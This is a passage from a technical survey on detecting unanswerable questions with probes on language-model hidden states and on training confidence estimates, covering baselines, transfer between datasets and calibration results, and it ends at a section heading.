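One way to check for this is to see how well the wording predicts the label without any hidden states. The simplest classifier of this kind, a bag of words, counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Kamiński and colleagues used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. In its basic form, the weight of word *w* in question *q* is

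$$\text{tfidf}(w,q)=\text{count}(w,q)\times\log\frac{N}{n_w},$$

where *N* is the number of questions and *n*_w is the number that contain *w*. With 600 questions, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of 0, because log 1 = 0. A word that occurs once in this question and in only six of the 600 has a weight of log 100, or 4.6. A classifier then predicts the label from these weights, much as a probe predicts it from a hidden state.

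| Dataset | Word-only AUROC | Origin of the two classes |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware, Wagner | 0.87 | different sources |
| SelfAware, Kamiński and colleagues | 0.94 | different sources |
| KUQ, Kamiński and colleagues | 0.94 | different sources |
| CREPE, Wagner | 0.59 | one web forum |
| MuSiQue, Kamiński and colleagues | 0.48 | same question, one paragraph replaced |
| SUM, Kamiński and colleagues | 0.24 | same problem, before and after an edit |

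The two SelfAware figures may differ because Wagner sampled 300 questions and Kamiński and colleagues sampled 600, so their classifier had more text to learn from. Both figures are high enough to cast doubt on whether probes with near-perfect scores on this dataset are detecting answerability. Wagner's probes reached 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware but only 0.69 to 0.73 on CREPE, where a question's wording reveals little about its label. False premises could also be harder to detect, and annotators sometimes disagree about them, so the difference in wording may not explain the whole drop.

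Even if a classifier given only the words scores well, that does not prove that a probe relies on words. Kamiński and colleagues found that hidden states still separated answerable from unanswerable questions among the SelfAware questions their word classifier got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, so the probe has access to more than individual words. This extra information could still be about genre, because a model can recognize a philosophical question from its phrasing and subject even when no single word identifies it.

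### What minimal pairs rule out

A minimal pair consists of an answerable and an unanswerable item that are almost identical. For example, one version of a word problem ends by stating that Eric has 6 points, and the other omits that statement. Words that don't appear in the statement occur equally often in both versions, so a word classifier can't use them to tell the versions apart. In the MuSiQue pairs of Kamiński and colleagues, even the question is the same. The unanswerable version replaces one supporting paragraph with the most similar paragraph that contains none of the needed answers.

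The score of 0.24 on SUM is far below chance, probably because some pairs were split between the training and test data. If a word classifier is trained on the answerable version of a problem, it will give a similar score to the unanswerable version in the test data, even though the two have opposite labels. The probes faced the same difficulty but beat the word classifiers by 0.44 to 0.72 AUROC on the math and passage datasets.

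Minimal pairs remove most clues from vocabulary and topic, but the editing can introduce others. In SUM, a problem with a number taken out may read awkwardly. In MuSiQue, the replacement paragraph may fit poorly with the others. Word counts would not capture either clue, but hidden states reflect word order and meaning, so a probe might detect both.

The first-layer baseline of Slobodkin and colleagues uses none of the words in the question or passage, so it is a much weaker check than a word classifier. It shows that the last layer holds information the first does not, but that information could still come from the wording.

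In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) scores probes by how far they beat the best classifier that sees only the prompt. The experiment tests whether a probe can predict that a model will refuse a factual question instead of answering it wrongly, so the labels describe the model's behaviour rather than answerability. All 147 refusals by Qwen3-1.7B were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. A classifier could therefore predict refusals well by detecting recent dates.

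Kazei compared each probe with four baselines, which used word counts, features such as length and year, the subject area, and the intended difficulty of the question. The Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.944, but its accuracy was only 7.4 percentage points above the best baseline. The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, no more than the variation between test splits. This comparison slightly favours the probes, because Kazei chose the best of many layers for each probe but the best of only four baselines.

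### Testing a probe on another dataset

A probe that relies on a shortcut found in only one dataset should fail on another, so researchers also train a probe on one dataset and test it on a second. Slobodkin and colleagues did this with SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. F1 fell when the probes were tested on a dataset they weren't trained on, but it stayed well above the first-layer baseline. Slobodkin and colleagues concluded that the probes largely detect an abstract answerability subspace instead of shallow features of each dataset.

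However, the unanswerable items in two of the three datasets contain substituted paragraphs. A probe that learned to recognize these paragraphs could transfer between the two datasets without detecting whether the answer was missing.

Wagner tested transfer between datasets that have much less in common. He used the same templates to write factual questions about well-known countries and invented ones. The questions about invented countries share no vocabulary or genre with the philosophical questions in SelfAware. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of 0.76 on the country questions, and one trained on the country questions had an AUROC of 0.64 on SelfAware.

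The wording of SelfAware is unlikely to explain the transferred probe's AUROC of 0.76, but that score is well below the 0.98 that Gemma's probe reached on SelfAware. Wagner ran the test on only this one small model. Because the invented names are unfamiliar, the probe could be responding to how familiar the subject is. The model's answer-confidence did better than the transferred probe, with an AUROC of 0.90. Wagner attributes this to the model hesitating over countries it recognizes as fictional.

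Probes trained on SelfAware also transferred to the false premises in CREPE, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 across five models. Probes trained on CREPE itself did only slightly better. Questions that nobody can answer and questions with false premises therefore seem to share some signal, but it is weak. Even at 0.70, a probe would rate a random false-premise question as more answerable than a random sound question 30% of the time.

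### Keeping the threshold fixed

A detector also needs a threshold in practice. Lavi and colleagues tested their difference-in-means direction and a logistic-regression classifier on new datasets without changing the threshold. Recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the direction.

Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so the table also gives the share of answerable questions flagged as unanswerable. The table covers some of the results for the direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

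| Direction from | Tested on | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 90.5% | 7.1% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 37.0% | 0.1% |

The direction transferred well from SQuAD 2.0 to RepLiQA. But it flagged most MuSiQue questions as unanswerable, whether or not they had an answer, when the threshold came from another dataset, and it missed most unanswerable questions in other datasets when the threshold came from MuSiQue. The very high recall on MuSiQue raises the average, so the fall of 7.4% makes the transfer look better than it was.

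Macro-F1 also counts mistakes on answerable questions. When the direction came from a different dataset, its macro-F1 was 1.8% to 11.9% higher than the classifier's on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions. On MuSiQue, the classifier's was 8.4% to 12.2% higher. For each of the two models, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 7 of the 12 combinations of training and test dataset.

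MuSiQue questions as a group seem to lie further along the direction, perhaps because they take several steps to answer and come with several paragraphs. Resetting the threshold on labelled questions from the new dataset recovers most of the direction's lost performance. Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold only for the direction, so a badly placed threshold may also explain some of the classifier's larger drop.

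Lavi and colleagues also applied the directions from their passage datasets to SelfAware and CREPE, where the questions have no passage. With the original thresholds, F1 was 46 to 57 on SelfAware and 36 to 46 on CREPE. With new thresholds, it rose to 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. The directions could not have been fitted to the wording of SelfAware, because they were calculated without its questions. Philosophical questions and trivia could still differ along these directions for a reason other than answerability.

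### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A linear probe has thousands of weights, which training can fit to the peculiarities of one dataset. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested probes that use single features from a sparse autoencoder and so have far fewer weights to fit.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. If **h** is the hidden state, **f** the list of feature values and **ĥ** the reconstruction, then

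$$\mathbf{f}=\sigma(W_e\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_e),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=W_d\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d,$$

where σ sets small values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants so that **ĥ** is close to **h** while most of **f** is zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to a recognizable concept, such as an error in a piece of code. This training does not use answerability labels. Labels are needed only afterwards, to find out which features are related to answerability.

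Heindrich and colleagues used autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, that Google researchers had trained on layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2. They used 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions to find the features that best predicted answerability, then fitted only a slope and a constant for each one. At layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD 2.0 questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

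They then tested the same features and probes on four other datasets. IDK resembles SQuAD 2.0. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. In the equation dataset, the model receives the values of two variables and has to calculate an expression that may contain a variable whose value isn't given. In the celebrity dataset, the model has to give the age of either a famous actor or a person with a randomly generated name.

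Transfer varied by dataset and layer. At layer 31, several features and the linear probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK and also did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. All the features did poorly on BoolQ. At layer 20, transfer was worse overall, and the probe and most of the selected features failed on the celebrity questions.

Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately and found for each a single feature with over 80% accuracy. They conclude that good features exist but the usual search fails to find ones that generalize. Alternatively, Gemma 2 may have no general answerability feature, and each search may have found something narrower, such as a feature for unfamiliar names.

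Selecting features on BoolQ instead of SQuAD 2.0 made the results considerably worse, although both datasets ask questions about passages. The unanswerable items in this version of BoolQ pair a question with a passage from a similar item, so they cover only one way a passage can lack the answer. Combinations of several features improved accuracy on the dataset used to select them, but on other datasets they did no better than the best single feature.

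The linear probes were also unreliable outside SQuAD 2.0. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD 2.0 questions. The probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on other datasets varied widely. Small differences between directions may barely affect accuracy on the training questions but greatly affect it on other datasets. Rewording the prompt in five ways had little effect on either the probes or the features.

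Wagner obtained better results with autoencoder features when he kept the form of the question fixed and changed only the country. In Gemma 2 2B, a score built from 16 features separated known from unknown items with an AUROC of 0.98 for capitals, 0.93 for official languages and 1.00 for currencies. Using the uncertainty of the model's output as the score gave an AUROC of at most 0.55. The "unknown" items were about real countries that the model knows less reliably, such as Nauru and the Comoros. These questions have answers, so the experiment tests whether the features track what the model knows, not whether they track answerability.

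### Transfer between reasons for having no answer

Kamiński and colleagues tested transfer most systematically, using their six models and six datasets. Two datasets contain math problems with missing information (SUM and UMWP), two have passages that lack the answer (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue), and two contain questions that nobody can answer (SelfAware and KUQ). They left out KUQ's ambiguous questions and those with false premises.

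They trained a logistic-regression probe on one dataset and applied it to another without adjusting anything. The table shows the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Datasets | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, both directions | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, both directions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Math and SQuAD 2.0, both directions | 0.38–0.94 |
| Math and MuSiQue, both directions | 0.17–0.90 |
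| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transferred consistently well when the questions lacked an answer for the same reason. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 on the MuSiQue pairs, where a word classifier trained on MuSiQue itself was at chance. This is strong evidence that the probes detect more than vocabulary. It also fits the threshold explanation for Lavi and colleagues' poor results on MuSiQue, since the ranking carried over even though a fixed threshold did not, but the two studies used different models.

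Transfer between math problems and passages ranged from excellent to worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.17 means the probe usually ranked answerable and unanswerable questions in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give 0.83, but a user would need labelled questions to know to reverse them.

These results depend on the layer. For each model, Kamiński and colleagues used the layer where probes worked best on average when trained and tested on the same dataset. When they based this choice on four of the datasets, transfer between math and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed the chosen layer in three models (from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B, for example) and widened the range to 0.38 to 0.94. Good performance within several datasets is therefore a poor guide to which layer will transfer between them.

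### Questions that nobody can answer

The chance-level transfer from SelfAware to SUM could mean that models represent questions whose answers nobody knows separately from questions with missing information. It could also mean that the SelfAware probe learned to tell philosophy from trivia, which doesn't help on math problems. Testing on KUQ can't settle this, because its two classes also come from different sources. A word classifier trained on either SelfAware or KUQ reached 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so even good transfer between them would be weak evidence that a probe reads answerability.

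Kamiński and colleagues therefore removed the part of each hidden state that the words could predict. If **x** holds the TF-IDF weights of a question, they used the training questions to fit a matrix *B* and a constant **c** that predict **h** from **x**, and kept only the remainder

$$\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{h}-(B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}).$$

Probes trained on the remainders still worked within SelfAware, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. The next table shows how well they transferred. "Math" is the average over SUM and UMWP, and the KUQ column averages both directions.

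| Model | SelfAware to SUM, before removal | SelfAware to SUM, after removal | SelfAware and KUQ, after removal | SelfAware to math, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

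Removing the dataset-specific wording improved transfer to SUM in every model. In three of them, transfer rose from near chance to at least 0.77, so their earlier failure seems to have come largely from that wording. If "nobody knows" had its own direction, SelfAware probes should also transfer better to KUQ than to math. They clearly do in Granite, but they transfer better to math in both Gemma models, and the difference is only 0.02 in the other three models.

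The angles between directions are just as inconclusive. Kamiński and colleagues first used the difference in means as each dataset's direction. In all six models, the "nobody knows" direction was 5 to 16 degrees further from the plane formed by the math and passage directions than those two were from each other. They then rescaled the hidden states to vary equally in every dimension, which is similar to the correction in the Fisher discriminant. The extra distance disappeared in all six models, and in three the "nobody knows" direction was significantly closer to the plane than the other two were to each other.

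Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the question is unresolved. Removing the part of a hidden state that word counts predict leaves some information about genre, and it may also remove information about answerability that correlates with certain words. A better test would need answerable and unanswerable questions of the same genre and with similar wording, which neither SelfAware nor KUQ provides.

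### Questions that become answerable during a conversation

In a conversation, a question may be unanswerable at first and become answerable once the user supplies more details. In one example from Kamiński and colleagues, Maria bakes muffins for a fundraiser. In separate messages, the user gives the number of trays, the number of muffins per tray, the price, and the share she gives away. A model can't calculate how much she will raise until it has all four.

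The dataset contains 423 conversations built from school math, short programming tasks and descriptions of data records. The model has to reply at 1,661 points in these conversations, and each point is labeled for whether the user has provided enough information so far. In 21% of the conversations, the user provides everything needed before the last message, so the question does not always become answerable at the end of the conversation.

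Probes trained on the single-question datasets did not transfer to conversations. In three of the four models tested, their AUROC at the middle and late layers was between 0.20 and 0.55, so they often ranked incomplete conversations as more answerable than complete ones. Probes at the first one or two layers scored 0.77 to 0.85, but Kamiński and colleagues attribute part of this to surface features of the text. In 74% to 98% of conversations across the four models, the transferred probes indicated that the model had enough information before it did, by one to two messages on average.

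The model's own earlier replies may be partly responsible, because they are in the conversation but not in the single questions. Leaving them out raised Granite's best transfer score from 0.789 to 0.829, which is too small a change to explain the failure at later layers.

New probes trained on the conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93. But a message's position in the conversation is enough to score 0.934, since the user supplies more information with every message. Kamiński and colleagues therefore compared only points with the same message number, using the second to fourth messages. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.79–0.81, and a TF-IDF classifier given only the user's messages scored 0.79.

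The hidden states contain information about whether the user has said enough, but these probes recover no more of it than a weighted word count does. Even among messages at the same position in a conversation, the label partly depends on the conversation's total length. A classifier given this length, the message's position, the type of task and the amount of text scored 0.89, higher than any of the probes. A real detector could not use the total length, because the later messages would not have been sent yet.

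## Training a confidence estimate on labelled questions

Logistic-regression probes for answerability are trained on answerability labels, and a separate line of research has used correctness labels for the same kind of training. Both methods produce a probability, and a developer decides later how high it must be before the system answers. A medical service might require 0.95 and a quiz app 0.5, using the same estimate. When a model is instead trained to reply that it cannot answer, the reply already includes the decision whether to answer.

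### Two targets

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked six open-weight models for the birth years of notable people. Mistral 7B answered 1892 for the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The question's answerability label is "answerable", and its correctness label for Mistral is "wrong". A good answerability estimate for this question should therefore be close to 1, and a good estimate of Mistral's correctness close to 0.

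The labels can also disagree the other way round. If a model replies that the cotangent of −540° is undefined, a grader may mark the reply as correct, although the question is unanswerable. If only a definite answer can count as correct, the two targets have a simple relation:

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{answerable})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answerable}).$$

A correctness estimate of 0.4 can mean that the question definitely has an answer and the model has a 40% chance of finding it, or that there is only a 40% chance an answer exists but the model would be sure to find it if it did. A threshold on the correctness estimate cannot separate these cases, so a system that has to treat them differently also needs an estimate of answerability.

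### Calibrating a choice between candidates

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) trained language models on correct answers to improve calibration. Their main experiments used the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA model, a question-answering version of Google's T5. Each question came with candidate answers, either multiple-choice options or phrases from a passage. The score *s*(*Y*) of a candidate *Y* is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its words, and a softmax over the candidates turns these scores into confidences.

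These confidences were often extreme. When asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, the model before calibration gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and the correct option, "photosynthesis", 0.00. Fine-tuning changed these to 0.14 and 0.83.

Jiang and colleagues tried two training objectives. One applies a cross-entropy loss to the candidates. If *Y* is the correct candidate and *C* the whole set, then

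$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(Y)}}{\sum_{Y'\in C}e^{s(Y')}}.$$

The other asks only that the correct candidate lead each rival by a margin *m*:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\sum_{Y'\in C,\;Y'\neq Y}\max\bigl(0,\;m+s(Y')-s(Y)\bigr).$$

When the margin is 1 and the correct candidate scores −1.0 against a single rival's −1.5, the margin loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once the lead reaches 1. The softmax loss never reaches zero, so it keeps rewarding a larger lead and more extreme confidence. This may be why the margin objective gave slightly better calibration on the multiple-choice questions.

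They then applied temperature scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and divides every candidate's score by one positive number τ before the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where *z*ᵢ is the score of candidate *i*. A temperature above 1 moves the confidences closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. The researchers choose τ to make the correct answers to some held-out labelled questions as probable as possible. When Kadavath and colleagues divided the logits of their assistant models by 2.5, they were using this method.

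Suppose three candidates have confidences of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Temperature scaling with τ = 1.35 changes these to about 0.82, 0.14 and 0.05. The first candidate still has the highest confidence, because temperature scaling never changes the order of the candidates for a question. It therefore cannot change the model's accuracy.

The table shows expected calibration error on datasets that the researchers had not used for training.

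| Method | Multiple choice | Harder multiple choice | Answers from a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.114 |
| Softmax objective | 0.065 | 0.161 | 0.110 |
| Margin objective | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| Adding temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.107 |
| Adding paraphrases and retrieved text as well | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

The last two rows build on the margin objective in the multiple-choice columns and on the original UnifiedQA in the passage column. On the harder questions, fine-tuning and temperature scaling together cut the gap between the model's confidence and its actual success rate by two thirds, although accuracy stayed at about 43%.

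A model can give very different probabilities to two wordings of the same answer. For one question, it gave the correct answer "devoted" a probability of 0.04 but its synonym "dedicated" 0.94. Jiang and colleagues therefore paraphrased each answer and added up the probabilities of the different wordings. They also gave the model text retrieved from Wikipedia. Combining all their methods produced the lowest calibration error on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, but lowered accuracy on them from 76.9% to 74.8%.

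The temperature fitted on the training datasets was 1.35, but the best value for the multiple-choice test datasets was 1.13. The fitted temperature therefore overcorrected and left the model underconfident on the test questions. In the example with three candidates, the top confidence is 0.82 at the fitted temperature and 0.87 at the best one.

Jiang and colleagues counted every candidate, not just the model's choice, so these errors are not comparable with those of most other studies. Kadavath and colleagues note that counting only the top choice gives a larger error.

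The passage questions included SQuAD 2.0, but Jiang and colleagues give no separate result for its unanswerable questions. Their confidence estimate is also poorly suited to detecting them. They kept five phrases from each passage as candidates and made the confidences add up to 1, so the top candidate always receives at least 0.2, even if all five are wrong. A wrong phrase that scores far above the other four can receive a confidence close to 1.

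### Training P(IK) on repeated answers

Kadavath and colleagues trained a confidence estimate, P(IK), that needs no candidate answers. P(IK) is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. A prompt can also produce it, but their main experiments use an extra output layer called a value head, which turns the hidden state of the question's last token into a single logit. This logit gives a probability *p*.

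The labels come from the model's 30 answers to each trivia question, which a program checked against the reference answer. If 12 of the 30 are correct, the target is 0.4. Kadavath and colleagues put 12 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 18 copies labelled "I don't know" into the training data, which has the same effect as one copy with a target of 0.4.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the target *t* and the prediction *p*:

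$$L=-\bigl[t\ln p+(1-t)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

For a target of 0.4 and a prediction of 0.7,

$$L=-(0.4\ln 0.7+0.6\ln 0.3)=0.143+0.722=0.865.$$

The loss is smallest when the prediction *p* equals the target *t*. Here the minimum is 0.673, at *p* = 0.4, and it is above zero because the copies of the question have conflicting labels. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is *p* − *t*, or 0.3 here, so a training step lowers the prediction. Each step updates the value head and the rest of the model.

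To test the estimate, Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the model's answers were correct. The question with 12 correct answers out of 30 counts as unknown, just like one the model never answers correctly. They report AUROC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 1 for known and 0 for unknown. Lower Brier scores are better, and predicting 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

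The table shows both scores for the 52-billion-parameter model, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks together.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
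| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School math problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On trivia, the estimate ranked questions well and was well calibrated. After training on trivia alone, it also ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities for them were poor (Brier score 0.194). It ranked questions from the other new tasks much less well. On the missing-word task, the model gave nearly every question a low probability, and its Brier score was worse than if it had always predicted 0.5.

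Training on more tasks helped even on the school math problems, which were in neither training set. But the estimate was mostly too low after training on trivia and too high after training on the four tasks. The same threshold could therefore be too strict for the first version and too lax for the second.

### What trained P(IK) responds to

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on questions without accompanying text, but it still changed when the prompt included new information. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt also contained a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Across the trivia questions, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones.

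Hints for the school math problems had a similar effect. Correct hints raised P(IK) more than hints that led to a wrong answer, which still raised it somewhat. Hints copied from another problem lowered it.

These experiments come closest to testing answerability because they vary whether the prompt contains useful information. But all the questions had answers, and an irrelevant hint is easier to recognize than a missing fact. A stronger test would add an article on the right subject that leaves out the answer, as SQuAD 2.0 does.

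P(IK) could also reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining texts and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right.

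Each model's estimate is therefore somewhat specific to that model, but the gaps are only 0.055 and 0.068. On the questions that only it could answer, each model's average estimate is still below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly classify the average one as unanswerable.

### Fine-tuning on graded answers

Training P(IK) requires 30 answers per question. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) uses one answer per question, marked right or wrong. Like P(True), its estimate takes the question and a proposed answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct, but it is trained on labels instead of relying on a prompt alone.

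The study compared three ways of using the labels. The simplest trains a small neural network on the last layer's hidden states and leaves the language model frozen. The second also adapts the language model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps a large weight matrix fixed, adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it, and trains only those two. At the study's rank of 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 new numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million it already has. The third combines LoRA with a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct, and the estimate comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies.

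Kapoor and colleagues trained confidence estimates on about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, using three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and their chat versions. One test used exam questions from 57 subjects with the answer options removed, so the models had to write their own answers. On these questions, training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat the methods without training, and worked nearly as well as training on 20,000. More examples kept helping, but by less after about 5,000.

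The network trained on top of the frozen language model beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. Good performance on open-ended questions required fine-tuning the language model as well, and LoRA with the prompt worked best. When trained on multiple-choice questions, LoRA with the prompt still did better on open-ended ones than the frozen-model network trained on open-ended questions.

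Prompting alone did much worse. Kapoor and colleagues asked models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families to judge whether an answer was true or to state their confidence in it. More accurate models had a slightly higher AUROC but no better calibration, and even the best did much worse than the weakest fine-tuned model, LLaMA-2 7B. The gap may be smaller for recent models, since stated confidence did well in Meyer and colleagues' 2026 experiment, although the trivia questions used there were probably easier than these exam questions.

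The training also included a penalty for moving the model's word probabilities far from their original values. This penalty lowered expected calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, averaged over the six models, but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Small choices in training can greatly change how trustworthy the probabilities are without much affecting the ranking.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's ranking while worsening its calibration. In a supplementary test, LLaMA-2 7B completed only 3.2% of its tasks correctly. Fine-tuning raised its AUROC from 56.9% to 80.0%, but also raised its calibration error from 41.0% to 46.4%. For the error to be that large, the model's average confidence after fine-tuning must have been above 40%. For Mistral 7B, which was right 27.4% of the time, fine-tuning improved both scores, reducing calibration error from 70.2% to 21.4%.

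The labels contain errors too. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, its accuracy scores for the answers differed from human graders' scores by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Grading by whether the reply contained the reference answer was worse, with an average difference of 16.8 points.

### Learning about answers or about questions

A model could do fairly well on this task without evaluating the answers. If it learns that LLaMA-2 usually fails on chemistry, it can give every chemistry answer a low confidence. To measure how much this contributes to performance, Kapoor and colleagues kept the correctness labels but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so the model could learn to predict the labels only from the questions.

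The resulting estimate was about as good as the frozen network's, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model something about whether an answer fits its question, while the frozen network's performance could come largely from recognizing difficult questions. In line with this, classifiers that used only general-purpose text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent a text's meaning) did about as well as the frozen network.

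The training also does not seem to depend on a model's access to its own knowledge. When trained to predict whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct, Mistral 7B did better than LLaMA-2 7B. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were slightly better at estimating their own knowledge than another model's, but their P(IK) estimate did not take an answer as input, so the two results need not conflict. If one model can judge another's answers, developers can also train a confidence estimate for a closed model, provided they can collect and grade its answers.

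Kapoor and colleagues then tried their method on SelfAware. Fine-tuning produced lower confidence in answers to the unanswerable questions than a true-or-false prompt did, and well-calibrated confidence on the answerable ones. This is evidence that training on correctness, without answerability labels, can make a model more cautious about unanswerable questions.

Kapoor and colleagues plot the confidences but report no AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so the result does not show how well the estimate detects the unanswerable ones. The low confidence could also reflect the philosophical style of many unanswerable SelfAware questions. A much better test would compare unanswerable questions with answerable ones that the model got wrong, since a good correctness estimate should give both low confidence.

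### Predicting correctness from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues returned to the question behind P(IK), whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict if it will answer correctly. They used the difference in means, as Lavi and colleagues did for answerability, but subtracted the average hidden state for questions the model got wrong from the average for questions it got right. They took each hidden state from the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. As with answerability, the score is a position along the resulting direction, not a probability.

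They calculated the direction from trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it to new tasks. They compared it with two other methods. In the first, they asked the model to state beforehand how likely it was to answer correctly. The second was a text classifier that predicted the correctness labels from an embedding of the question, without using the model's hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

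| Questions | Direction | Stated confidence | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School math problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

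The direction beat stated confidence in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, largely because stated confidence was poor. For several models it was no better than chance. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the best model at stating its confidence on arithmetic, and there its stated confidence beat its direction, with an AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.835. The results therefore do not show that a probe would beat stated confidence in larger or newer models.

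The text classifier did better than the direction on the trivia questions for five of the six models, but usually worse on the other factual questions and much worse on arithmetic. On trivia, it probably relied on topics and phrasing that do not carry over to other datasets. The hidden states seem to contain more general information about whether the model will recall a fact correctly.

That signal did not help with the school math problems, possibly because solving them depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its hidden state. The direction also varied with the training questions. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, though those for cities and notable people were among the few exceptions. The direction from the trivia questions transferred best, probably because those questions cover so many subjects.

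The method needs few labels because it only has to estimate two averages. About 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 gave results as good as the full set of about 48,500. However, a threshold set on one kind of question may not work on another. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked the questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.840, but with the trivia threshold it classified only 50.0% of them correctly. A direction and threshold from the city questions classified 77.4% correctly.

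None of the six datasets contains unanswerable questions, so the experiment does not show whether low scores also identify those. The closest evidence is that some models replied "I don't know" without being invited to, and the questions that received this reply had even lower scores than those the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as incorrect when training the direction, which may explain some of this difference.

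The errors can be large in individual cases. The question about Milne's birth year had one of the highest scores among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B got wrong. A threshold low enough to accept most of the model's correct answers would probably have accepted this wrong answer too.

### Estimating the same target without training

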